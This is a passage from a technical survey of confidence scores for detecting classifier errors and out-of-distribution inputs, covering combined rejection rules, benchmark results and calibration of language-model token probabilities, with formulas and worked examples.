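| (2, −1, −1) | 0.91 | 2 | 2.10 |

The first input might be a pickup, which has strong features of both cars and trucks. The second might be a bicycle, which has only weak features, most of them a car's. The MSP ranks the pickup as more suspicious, which is right for finding errors among familiar vehicles. For finding new classes, the bicycle should rank as more suspicious, as it does under the other two scores.

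### Training with example outliers

Outlier Exposure changes the classifier instead of the score. It adds a second term to the training loss, which rewards equal probabilities for all $K$ classes on a collection of example outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log\hat p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_k\log\hat p_k(x)\Big].$$

The argument that made the class posterior the target of ordinary training now gives a different target. If $r(x)$ is the density ratio between the example outliers and the training inputs, the loss is lowest when

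$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{\eta_k(x)+\lambda\, r(x)/K}{1+\lambda\, r(x)} .$$

With this target, the MSP falls towards $1/K$ as $r$ grows, whereas the target in ordinary training does not depend on $r$. For three classes, $\lambda=0.5$ and a largest class probability of 0.98, the MSP is 0.98 where there are no outliers, 0.66 where $r=2$ and 0.39 where $r=20$.

Training on outliers provides the quantity an OOD detector needs, but only for the outliers in the training collection. It also mixes two kinds of uncertainty, because an MSP of 0.66 could mean an ambiguous vehicle or a probable outlier. Where the in-distribution and outlier distributions overlap, 1−MSP no longer estimates the conditional Bayes risk.

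### Unseen classes near to and far from the training classes

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under one protocol. It divides the OOD datasets into near-OOD, which are hard to tell from the training data, and far-OOD, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the paper grouped the datasets by how well detectors did on them, which partly explains why the near-OOD results there are lower. Each cell gives the near-OOD and then the far-OOD AUROC in percent. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

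| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy score | 87.6 / 91.2 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
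| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 84.8 / 89.0 | – |

ASH removes weak features and rescales the rest before computing the energy score. On ImageNet, it beats the MSP by more than ten points on far-OOD inputs and by about two points on near-OOD inputs, but it does far worse than the MSP on CIFAR-10. No method is best on every benchmark, and on ImageNet-200 the MSP detects near-OOD inputs better than every other score in the table that doesn't require training on outliers.

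Training also affects detection. AugMix, which trains on blends of several altered copies of an image, raised the near-OOD result on ImageNet to 77.5% for the MSP and 82.2% for ASH. ASH lost much of its performance on vision transformers, so its advantage also depends on the network.

Outlier Exposure has the best near-OOD results in both columns where it appears, but it lowers accuracy by about half a point. Zhang and colleagues note that it helps mainly when the example outliers resemble the test inputs, as the formula for its target implies. On ImageNet-200, it did worse than the plain MSP for far-OOD inputs. They give no ImageNet result because they could not easily find training outliers that did not overlap with the test classes.

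The MSP detects out-of-distribution inputs less well when a test counts altered images of familiar classes as in-distribution. On ImageNet, its AUROC falls from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD inputs and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD inputs. Most other detectors also lose more than ten points on near-OOD inputs.

### New classes or new styles of image

Some of the newer scores' advantage may come from differences in how the images look. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) separates this effect from that of new classes. Its 31,807 images of 637 new classes come from the same larger collection as ImageNet, so the photographs have a similar style, and it excludes classes that people could confuse with the thousand familiar ones. The paper compares these images with OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different source. The table gives the average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks.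 In the last column, the detector must separate correctly classified familiar images from both misclassified ones and images of new classes.

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Errors and new classes, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
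| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 55.0% |

ASH beats the MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but on ImageNet-OOD no tested score beats the MSP by as much as one point. One photograph illustrates the cause. Zooming in on an ostrich left the network's label and its 98% confidence almost unchanged, and the MSP still ranked the image above 95% of the new-class images. The energy score ranked the original photograph above 99% of them but the zoomed version above only 84%, and with two other recent scores the ranking fell to about 61%.

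The MSP and the maximum logit swap order in the last column. Yang and colleagues found that the two rank the new-class images almost identically. The maximum logit gains its small advantage by ranking mislabelled familiar images as safer, as it did with the pickup. That is an improvement if the only aim is to find new classes, but it makes the score worse for a user who wants to avoid wrong labels.

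All these scores miss some new classes because those classes share most of their features with a known class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap": the more a new class resembles a training class, the more confidently a network mistakes it for that class. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that scores computed from a fixed classifier often stop improving on such classes.

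### Large pretrained and vision-language models

Pretraining gives a network more features, which should reduce the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues adapted an ImageNet-pretrained network to five tasks, including satellite images, flowers and pets. For each task, they used the other four as OOD inputs. The MSP's AUROC averaged 99.0% and the density model's 100.0%. These comparisons are easy because images from different tasks, such as satellite images and pets, look very different.

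On ImageNet, a harder test, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary vision transformer with two pretrained models of the same size. One was DINOv2, which learned its features from unlabelled images. With a simple classifier on top, it did better than the ordinary transformer in every comparison. The other was CLIP, used without further training. It did much better on far-OOD inputs but had mixed results on near-OOD ones.

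CLIP also changes what "out-of-distribution" means. Because it compares images with written class descriptions, a user can replace the classes by typing a different list. An input is then out-of-distribution if its class is missing from the list, even if CLIP's pretraining data included thousands of examples of that class. Newer detectors can use this flexibility by, for example, adding "bicycle" to a list of motor vehicles. A score computed from the original three logits cannot use the added class name. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the newer methods by whether they use outlier images and whether they have access to the names of the unseen classes.

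In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) report that these methods now do so well on older benchmarks that it is hard to compare them. They built three harder benchmarks, which include new classes that are difficult to distinguish from the known ones, altered images of familiar classes, and data from real applications. Recent CLIP-based detectors struggled to varying degrees on all three, and none was consistently the best.

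## Rejecting errors and out-of-distribution inputs with one rule

A system that sorts cars, trucks and buses can fail by mislabelling one of them or by giving a bicycle any label at all. To avoid both failures, the system should accept an input only if it comes from the training distribution and the network labels it correctly. Xia and Bouganis, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this combined task SCOD. Rejecting a car does no harm if the network would have mislabelled it, so a score for this task need not distinguish errors from out-of-distribution inputs.

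### The optimal rule

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rule by giving weights to three outcomes: mislabelling an accepted in-distribution input ($w_e$), accepting an OOD input ($w_o$) and rejecting an in-distribution input ($w_r$). The total cost is

$$w_e\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{accepted, mislabelled}) + w_o\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{accepted}) + w_r\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{rejected}),$$

where $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are shares of the inputs from each source.

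As with Chow's rule, the system can choose the cheaper action separately at each input. Accepting the inputs in a small region around $x$, with the most probable label, adds $w_e\,p_{\text{in}}(x)(1-\max_k\eta_k(x)) + w_o\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$ to the cost, in proportion to the region's size. Rejecting them adds $w_r\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Dividing both by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule:

$$\text{reject } x \text{ when}\quad w_e\big(1-\max_k\eta_k(x)\big) + w_o\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > w_r .$$

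If $w_o=0$, this is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of $w_r/w_e$. If $w_e=0$, it is the density-ratio test with a threshold of $w_r/w_o$. Where no training input can occur, the system should always reject.

The weights depend on the share $\pi$ of inputs that are OOD and on the loss from each kind of decision. Suppose accepting an error has a loss of 1, accepting an OOD input has a loss of $C$, and rejecting any input has a loss of $c$. Then $w_e=1-\pi$, $w_r=(1-\pi)c$ and $w_o=\pi(C-c)$. With $\pi=0.1$, $C=1$ and $c=0.3$, the weights are 0.9, 0.27 and 0.07. The table applies the rule to three photographs, assuming exact class probabilities.

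| Photograph | MSP | Density ratio | Weighted sum | Decision (limit 0.27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow shape, labelled "car" | 0.97 | 5 | 0.027 + 0.350 = 0.377 | reject |
| Hazy car | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.225 + 0.007 = 0.232 | accept |
| Distant truck or bus | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.450 + 0.007 = 0.457 | reject |

The network assigns a probability close to 1 to the narrow shape being a car rather than a truck or a bus, but such shapes are five times as common among bicycles as among the three known classes. Any MSP threshold that rejects the narrow shape also rejects the hazy car, and no threshold on the density ratio can separate the hazy car from the distant vehicle.

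When an accepted OOD input costs the same as any other wrong label, the rule has a simpler reading. Writing $p_{\text{mix}}$ for the density of all inputs the system receives, the probability that the label is correct is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}\,\max_k\eta_k(x).$$

The probability of a correct label is 0.62 for the narrow shape, 0.74 for the hazy car and 0.49 for the distant vehicle, and the system should accept anything above 0.7. This rule agrees with Heng and Soh's likelihood-ratio result, which holds for inputs from any source. But if accepting a bicycle is worse than mistaking a truck for a bus, the probability of a wrong label is not enough, and the system has to weigh the two risks separately.

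### Why better OOD detection can hurt the combined task

Suppose a classifier receives an out-of-distribution (OOD) bicycle, a truck that it misclassifies, and two cars that it classifies correctly. One score ranks them, from most to least suspicious, as truck, bicycle, car, car. Its AUROC for OOD detection is 67%, because it ranks the truck, which is in-distribution, above the bicycle. Another score ranks them as bicycle, car, truck, car, and its AUROC for OOD detection is 100%. For the combined task, where the truck and the bicycle are both positives, the first score has an AUROC of 100% and the second has 75%.

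Xia and Bouganis found the same conflict in trained networks. They used a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with photographs of unfamiliar species as OOD inputs. The energy score detected OOD inputs better than the MSP did, but only because it ranked misclassified images as safer, as the maximum logit did on ImageNet-OOD. The energy score was no better at separating OOD images from correctly classified ones, so it was worse for the combined task.

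They propose a score called SIRC that keeps the MSP's ranking of familiar inputs and adds information from the network's features. Let $t$ be the number of standard deviations by which an input's familiarity score falls below the average for in-distribution data. With their default settings, and the sign changed so that high values mean rejection, SIRC is

$$(1-\text{MSP})\,\big(1+e^{\,t-3}\big).$$

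For a typical familiar input, $t$ is 0 and the second factor is 1.05, so SIRC nearly equals 1−MSP. At $t=3$ the factor is 2, and at $t=6$ it is about 21. An input with an MSP of 0.97 and $t=6$ scores 0.63, compared with 0.26 for a typical input with an MSP of 0.75.

The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50, averaged over five training runs. The OOD column also averages over nine datasets. The residual measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data, and ViM adds it to the energy score.

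| Score | Errors against correct labels | OOD inputs against correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Energy score | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 90.1% | 93.4% |

SIRC improves OOD detection with almost no loss in error detection. It is also robust to an uninformative familiarity score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone did worse than chance, but the SIRC scores that used it performed close to the MSP and the entropy.

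Narasimhan and colleagues point out that SIRC multiplies its two parts, while the optimal rule adds them. The difference matters for very confident predictions. An input with an MSP of 0.9999 and $t=6$ has a SIRC score of only 0.002, and at an MSP of exactly 1 the score is zero no matter how strange the input looks. The optimal rule can reject an input at any MSP if the density ratio is high enough.

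### Estimating the density ratio

The network's 1−MSP can stand in for the conditional Bayes risk, but the density ratio needs another source. One option is to collect unlabelled inputs from the deployed system. If a share $w$ of them are OOD, their density is related to the training density by

$$\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = (1-w) + w\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} .$$

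A second classifier, trained to tell the collected inputs from training inputs, estimates the left side. Solving the equation then gives the density ratio. For the narrow shape with $w=0.1$, the left side is 1.4, and (1.4 − 0.9)/0.1 gives back the ratio of 5.

This calculation is sensitive to $w$. Using 0.05 would give a ratio of 9, and using 0.2 would give 3. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate $w$ from a few inputs that are certainly not OOD, for which the left side equals $1-w$. If all wrong labels are penalized equally and the deployed mix stays the same, inputs can be ranked without knowing $w$. The probability of a correct label is proportional to $\max_k\eta_k(x)$ divided by the left side, so an error in estimating $w$ affects only the threshold.

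When no OOD data is available, Narasimhan and colleagues substitute an existing OOD score for $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$. They prove that a rule built from estimates has an excess loss of at most four times the sum of two average errors, one in the class probabilities and one in the estimated probability that an input is in-distribution. This guarantee is weak without OOD data, because nothing ensures that a score such as the residual is close to a ratio of densities.

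Another option is to generate the missing examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) trains a Llama-2 language model to classify text as positive, negative or OOD, with synthetic text as the OOD examples. In one test on toxic language, rejecting 20% of all inputs removed 60% of the OOD ones. At the same rejection rate, DICE, an existing OOD score, removed 34%, and random rejection would remove 20%.

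### Experiments against the MSP

Narasimhan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on equal numbers of familiar and OOD images. They assigned a penalty of 0.75 to each accepted OOD image and 0.25 to each accepted familiar image that was misclassified, then averaged the penalty per accepted image over all rejection rates. Lower scores are better. For the last two rows of the table, they also trained on unlabelled images, 10% of which came from the OOD dataset used in the test.

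| Method | House numbers | Scenes | Textures | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.344 | 0.342 |
| SIRC with residual | 0.258 | 0.333 | 0.311 | 0.341 |
| Optimal rule with residual | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.264 | 0.342 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.264 | 0.255 |
| Optimal rule with estimated ratio | 0.221 | 0.199 | 0.218 | 0.225 |

On scenes and Open Images, most of the improvement over the MSP comes from the extra data, since Outlier Exposure also achieves much of it. The form of the rule adds a smaller gain. The rule outperforms SIRC most clearly on house numbers and textures, where both methods use the same residual.

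On ImageNet, without OOD data, the result depended on the score that replaced the density ratio. With the residual, the rule beat the MSP on five of eight OOD datasets, but on one of the others its loss was 0.378, against 0.325 for the MSP. With the magnitude of the feature vector, it did worse than the MSP on all eight. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their rule often does worse than SIRC when the estimated ratio is poor. SIRC stays close to the MSP for most familiar inputs, which limits the harm from a bad second score.

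### A version that does not need the OOD share

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, start from a different goal. The designer requires the system to accept at least a share $\tau$ of in-distribution inputs. Subject to that, the system minimises $(1-\alpha)$ times the selective risk on those inputs plus $\alpha$ times the share of OOD inputs it accepts. The optimal score is again a weighted sum:

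$$1-\max_k\eta_k(x) + \frac{\alpha\tau}{1-\alpha}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} .$$

The factor $\tau$ appears because the selective risk divides the errors by the share accepted. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\tau=0.9$, the weight on the density ratio is 0.9. The designer can set the threshold using only in-distribution data, by accepting the 90% with the lowest scores.

Neither the weight nor the threshold depends on the share of OOD inputs, which Franc and colleagues present as a practical advantage because this share is usually unknown and may change. But $\alpha$ weighs one rate against another, so a designer who knows how much harm each accepted OOD input does still needs to know how many will arrive to choose $\alpha$ sensibly.

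Franc and colleagues also prove that, as in OOD detection, no method for the combined task can learn a nearly optimal system for every possible OOD distribution from in-distribution data alone, unless it has only one acceptance rule to choose from. Their method, POSCOD, therefore also uses an unlabelled mixture. It estimates the OOD share as an extra parameter of the second classifier, which is exactly right if the features of both sources have normal distributions with the same covariance.

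They tested it on ImageNet with $\alpha=0.5$, using up to half of each OOD dataset for training and the rest for testing. The table gives the quantity they minimise, in percent, averaged over all values of $\tau$. SSB-hard and NINCO contain new classes that are hard to tell from ImageNet's.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
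| POSCOD ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| SIRC with POSCOD ratio | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Weighted sum with POSCOD ratio | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| SIRC with residual | 17.5 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| Weighted sum with ASH | 18.7 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

The weighted sum with the estimated ratio cuts the MSP's figure by about half or more on all four datasets, although the ratio alone does worse than the MSP on three of them. A good density ratio removes OOD inputs but leaves the errors on familiar images, so it has to be combined with the MSP.

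The large advantage disappears in the last two rows, which use no OOD examples. The weighted sum with ASH is much better than the MSP on plants from iNaturalist and on textures, but worse on SSB-hard. Even with OOD data, the result depends on the estimate. When Franc and colleagues used an ordinary binary classifier that did not account for the familiar images in the mixture, SIRC beat the weighted sum on iNaturalist (4.3 versus 5.2).

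### Separate thresholds for the two scores

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li et al.) uses two thresholds instead of a sum. The system accepts an input only if its MSP and its OOD score both pass. This rule is easy to apply but not optimal, because it can accept inputs that are moderately risky on both counts. With the weights from the three photographs, an input with an MSP of 0.8 and a density ratio of 3 has a weighted sum of 0.39, so the system should reject it. Thresholds of 0.7 for the MSP and 3.9 for the ratio, each of which would be right if the other risk were zero, would accept it.

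They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve that counts accepted OOD inputs as errors. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, the MSP alone gave an area of 0.241 on near-OOD inputs and 0.098 on far-OOD ones. The lowest areas from any version of SIRC or of Narasimhan and colleagues' rule without OOD data were higher, at 0.244 and 0.102. Combining the MSP with a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance reduced the area to 0.226 and 0.077.

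The improvement from the second threshold is optimistic because the measure uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, so adding a second score can never worsen the result. In a more informative test on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then applied them to MNIST digits. The F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of accepted correct labels, was 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for the MSP alone. Thresholds chosen on the digits would have given 31.9%, with an MSP threshold of 0.37 instead of 0.93.

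Better training can help as much as a second score. Li and colleagues' training method, SURE+, combines stronger image augmentation, a search for flat minima and averaging of the network's weights. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the area for the MSP alone from 0.202 to 0.173 on near-OOD inputs and from 0.368 to 0.314 on far-OOD inputs. With ordinary training, the best second score lowered the area to 0.196 and 0.313. Part of the gain from SURE+ comes from accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%.

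### When the share, the costs or the OOD inputs are misjudged

The optimal rule depends on what the OOD inputs look like, how common they are, and the penalty for each kind of mistake, none of which a classifier can supply. A wrong guess about any of them can reverse a decision. With the penalties used for the three photographs, the system should reject the narrow shape only if bicycles make up more than about 7% of inputs. A designer who expects 10% when the true share is 1% will reject many familiar vehicles that the network labels correctly.

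The share also changes which score works best. The table gives Narasimhan and colleagues' results for CIFAR-100 with house numbers as OOD inputs, using the same costs as before.

| Share of OOD inputs | MSP | Maximum logit | Optimal rule with residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.062 |
| 25% | 0.166 | 0.154 | 0.110 |
| 50% | 0.307 | 0.281 | 0.205 |
| 75% | 0.488 | 0.461 | 0.378 |
| 99% | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.719 |

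When OOD inputs are rare, the MSP is nearly as good as the combined rule and better than the maximum logit. The combined rule helps most when both kinds of input are common. Narasimhan and colleagues gave the combined rule the true share of OOD inputs in these tests, though they report that it was robust to this setting.

Changing the costs has a similar effect. With scenes as the OOD inputs, the MSP did slightly better than the maximum logit (0.271 against 0.275) when accepted errors and accepted OOD images cost the same. When an accepted OOD image cost nine times as much, the maximum logit did better (0.359 against 0.376). Xia and Bouganis found that the MSP was the best score when errors on familiar images made up most of the cost, and that other scores overtook it as OOD inputs became more common or more costly. But on OOD images that resembled the training classes, the energy score and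 ViM did worse than the MSP at every share and cost they tried.

A wrong guess about what the OOD inputs look like is harder to correct, because adjusting the weights cannot fix a misleading density ratio. When Narasimhan and colleagues estimated the ratio from Open Images photographs, the rule's cost on scenes was 0.182, compared with 0.338 for the MSP. With the same estimate, its cost on house numbers was 0.315, slightly worse than the MSP's 0.307.

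## The largest probability as an error signal in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It acts as a classifier at each step, using a softmax to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, so each step has its own MSP. The model can answer a multiple-choice question in a single step, but a written answer may spread the same information over a sentence or several pages of reasoning, so the score has to be adapted to multiple steps.

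### Multiple-choice answers

When a multiple-choice prompt asks only for the letter of the answer, the task is ordinary classification with the options as classes. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested the MSP on 14 chat-tuned models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They used up to 6,000 questions from each of five datasets, on subjects such as school science, common misconceptions and ambiguous pronouns, with two wordings of the instructions. They always took the model's most probable token as its output and recorded the MSP at the answer letter. The table gives averages for eight of the models.

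| Model | Accuracy | AUROC for errors, MSP | AUROC for errors, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | – |

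Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but the MSP still separated their errors from their correct answers better than chance, except in the weakest models. It also beat the largest logit on 10 of the 12 models whose logits were available.

Across the 14 models, accuracy correlated strongly with AUROC (0.83) but not significantly with calibration error (−0.21). Plaut and colleagues infer that the ranking will improve as models become more capable, but calibration will not. SOLAR and Mixtral are exceptions to this tendency, and among image classifiers accuracy was a poor predictor of how good the ranking was. AUROC also depended on the kind of question. It averaged only 57.9% on the ambiguous pronouns, although the models answered these questions about as accurately as the others.

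Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain. A correct answer earned one point, an abstention earned none, and a wrong answer lost $c$ points. By Chow's rule, the model should answer when its probability of being right is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 2/3 for $c=2$. If the MSP were calibrated, they could apply this threshold to it directly, without labelled data. Because these models were overconfident, they instead used 20 labelled questions to choose thresholds. With $c=2$, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, but it abstained on 61% of them. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 60.0 to 65.2.

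A model's stated confidence is a much worse error signal than the probability it assigns to its answer. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams and asked each for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The stated confidence had an AUROC between 51% and 70%, compared with 70% to 87% for the probability of the answer letter. For GPT-4o, the best threshold on that probability rounded to 100%. Answers above it were right 98% of the time and answers below it 66%, though they picked the threshold on the same questions. They could not test Claude or Gemini models, which did not give users token probabilities at the time.

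### What later training does to the probabilities

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy of the next token, which pushes the model's probabilities towards the true ones, as it does in an image classifier. Developers then tune the model to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares pretrained and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a collection of questions from 57 subjects. It measures calibration over all four answer options, not only the top one. Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error.

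| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% / 6.6% | 68.8% / 11.8% | 69.1% / 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% / 5.7% | 78.6% / 8.0% | 79.3% / 10.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% / 4.0% | 82.1% / 11.3% | 83.2% / 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% / 6.2% | 57.0% / 38.4% | 58.1% / 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% / 10.3% | 74.4% / 22.3% | 74.5% / 24.5% |

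Tuning made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. The chat format added a smaller error. In a separate test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models whether a given answer was true. On average, the models assigned "true" a probability 16 percentage points higher when the conversation presented the answer as their own than when it presented the answer as the user's.

A simplified calculation shows how reinforcement learning can spoil calibration and leave the ranking intact. Suppose a pretrained model correctly gives one of two options a probability $p$ of being right, and training pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $p$ is above one half, the highest reward comes from always choosing that option, which means an MSP of 1 whatever $p$ is. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If this is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence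 from it, the best new probability $q$ satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{(2p-1)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a $p$ of 0.6 becomes 0.917 and a $p$ of 0.8 becomes 0.9994. Both are far too high, but they are still in the right order.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, provide some evidence that the training objective affects calibration. They compared three versions of one Mistral model on free-text questions. The pretrained version and one tuned with cross-entropy on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which had also been trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. However, cross-entropy does not guarantee good calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning, regardless of the dataset used, and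 finds that label smoothing during tuning reduces the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Label smoothing worsened the ranking in image classifiers, so it would be worth checking the AUROC before adopting it for error detection.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, describe a more extreme effect in which many tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter for every question. They argue that such scores have lost the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, so no recalibration can help, but this is too strong as a general claim. GPT-4o's scores in the medical test were also crowded against 100%, and they had the highest AUROC of the nine models. The information is lost only if the scores become equal, for example through rounding, or if their order stops tracking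 errors.

The problem persists in 2026, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of it to benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. In Chow's terms, a rejection then carries the same penalty as an error, so the optimal policy is never to abstain.

### Free text and the most likely sequence

For free text, zero-one loss can treat the whole answer as one label, which is right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. A sequence $y$ of $T$ tokens has the probability

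$$p(y\mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

and the earlier derivation goes through with sequences in place of classes. The conditional Bayes risk is $1-\max_y p(y\mid x)$, or one minus the probability of the most likely sequence. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, derive this score, which other researchers had already used as a baseline without a justification. (In this literature, "MSP" often stands for maximum sequence probability.) Their derivation averages over the model's own possible outputs. Strictly, the score is therefore the probability that a fresh sample would differ from the most likely text, and it becomes an error probability only if the model's distribution matches that of the reference answers.

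Searching every possible sequence is infeasible, so Aichberger and colleagues use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and score the result by its negative log probability. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.6 or "It" with probability 0.4, and their most probable continuations have probabilities 0.5 and 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "The" and produces a sequence with probability 0.30, but the best sequence starting with "It" has probability 0.36. In their experiments, more thorough searches improved the score only slightly.

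They tested it on three sets of questions, one each of trivia, search-engine queries and arithmetic, using pretrained and tuned versions of three models. They compared it mainly with two entropies estimated from ten sampled answers. Predictive entropy averages the negative log probabilities of the samples, while discrete semantic entropy groups samples with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the group frequencies. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the six models.

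| Score | Outputs needed | Short answers | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy sequence probability | 1 | 82.6% | 61.7% |
| The same, averaged per token | 1 | 81.5% | 54.7% |
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 77.9% | 56.3% |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | 80.7% | 60.6% |

Across all 18 combinations of model, answer style and correctness check, the greedy score averaged 72.1%, compared with 70.7% for discrete semantic entropy, the best sampling method. The greedy score came first in 13 of the 18, and its lead was statistically significant in five. The advantage is modest, but the greedy score requires only about a tenth as much generated text.

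These figures depend on how answers are checked for correctness. For the short answers in the table, Aichberger and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its words overlapped enough with the reference. When another language model judged short answers instead, the greedy score's AUROC fell to 72.0%. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) points out that some automatic checks favour short answers, as the sequence probability does. This shared bias can make the score look better at finding errors than it is.

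### One answer in several wordings

The AUROC of 61.7% on full sentences is not much better than chance, and one reason is that exact matching is the wrong loss for most questions. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia has these probabilities:

| Text | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.3 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.3 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.3 | Canberra |
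| "Sydney" | 0.1 | Sydney |

The most likely sequence has a probability of 0.3, so the sequence score gives a risk of 0.7. This counts the other two wordings as errors, even though all three are correct. The risk over meanings is only 0.1.

This can reverse the ranking. If a second question has one wording for each answer, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, its risk is 0.4 whether we score sequences or meanings. The sequence score would flag the question about Australia first, although the model is four times as likely to be wrong about the second question. Splitting probability across wordings can also change which answer scores highest. If three correct wordings have probability 0.2 each and a wrong answer has 0.4, the most likely sequence is the wrong answer, even though the correct meaning has a total probability of 0.6.

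The remedy is to apply zero-one loss to meanings. If $C$ is a set of texts with the same meaning, its probability is the sum over its members, and the conditional Bayes risk becomes

$$1-\max_C \sum_{y\in C} p(y\mid x).$$

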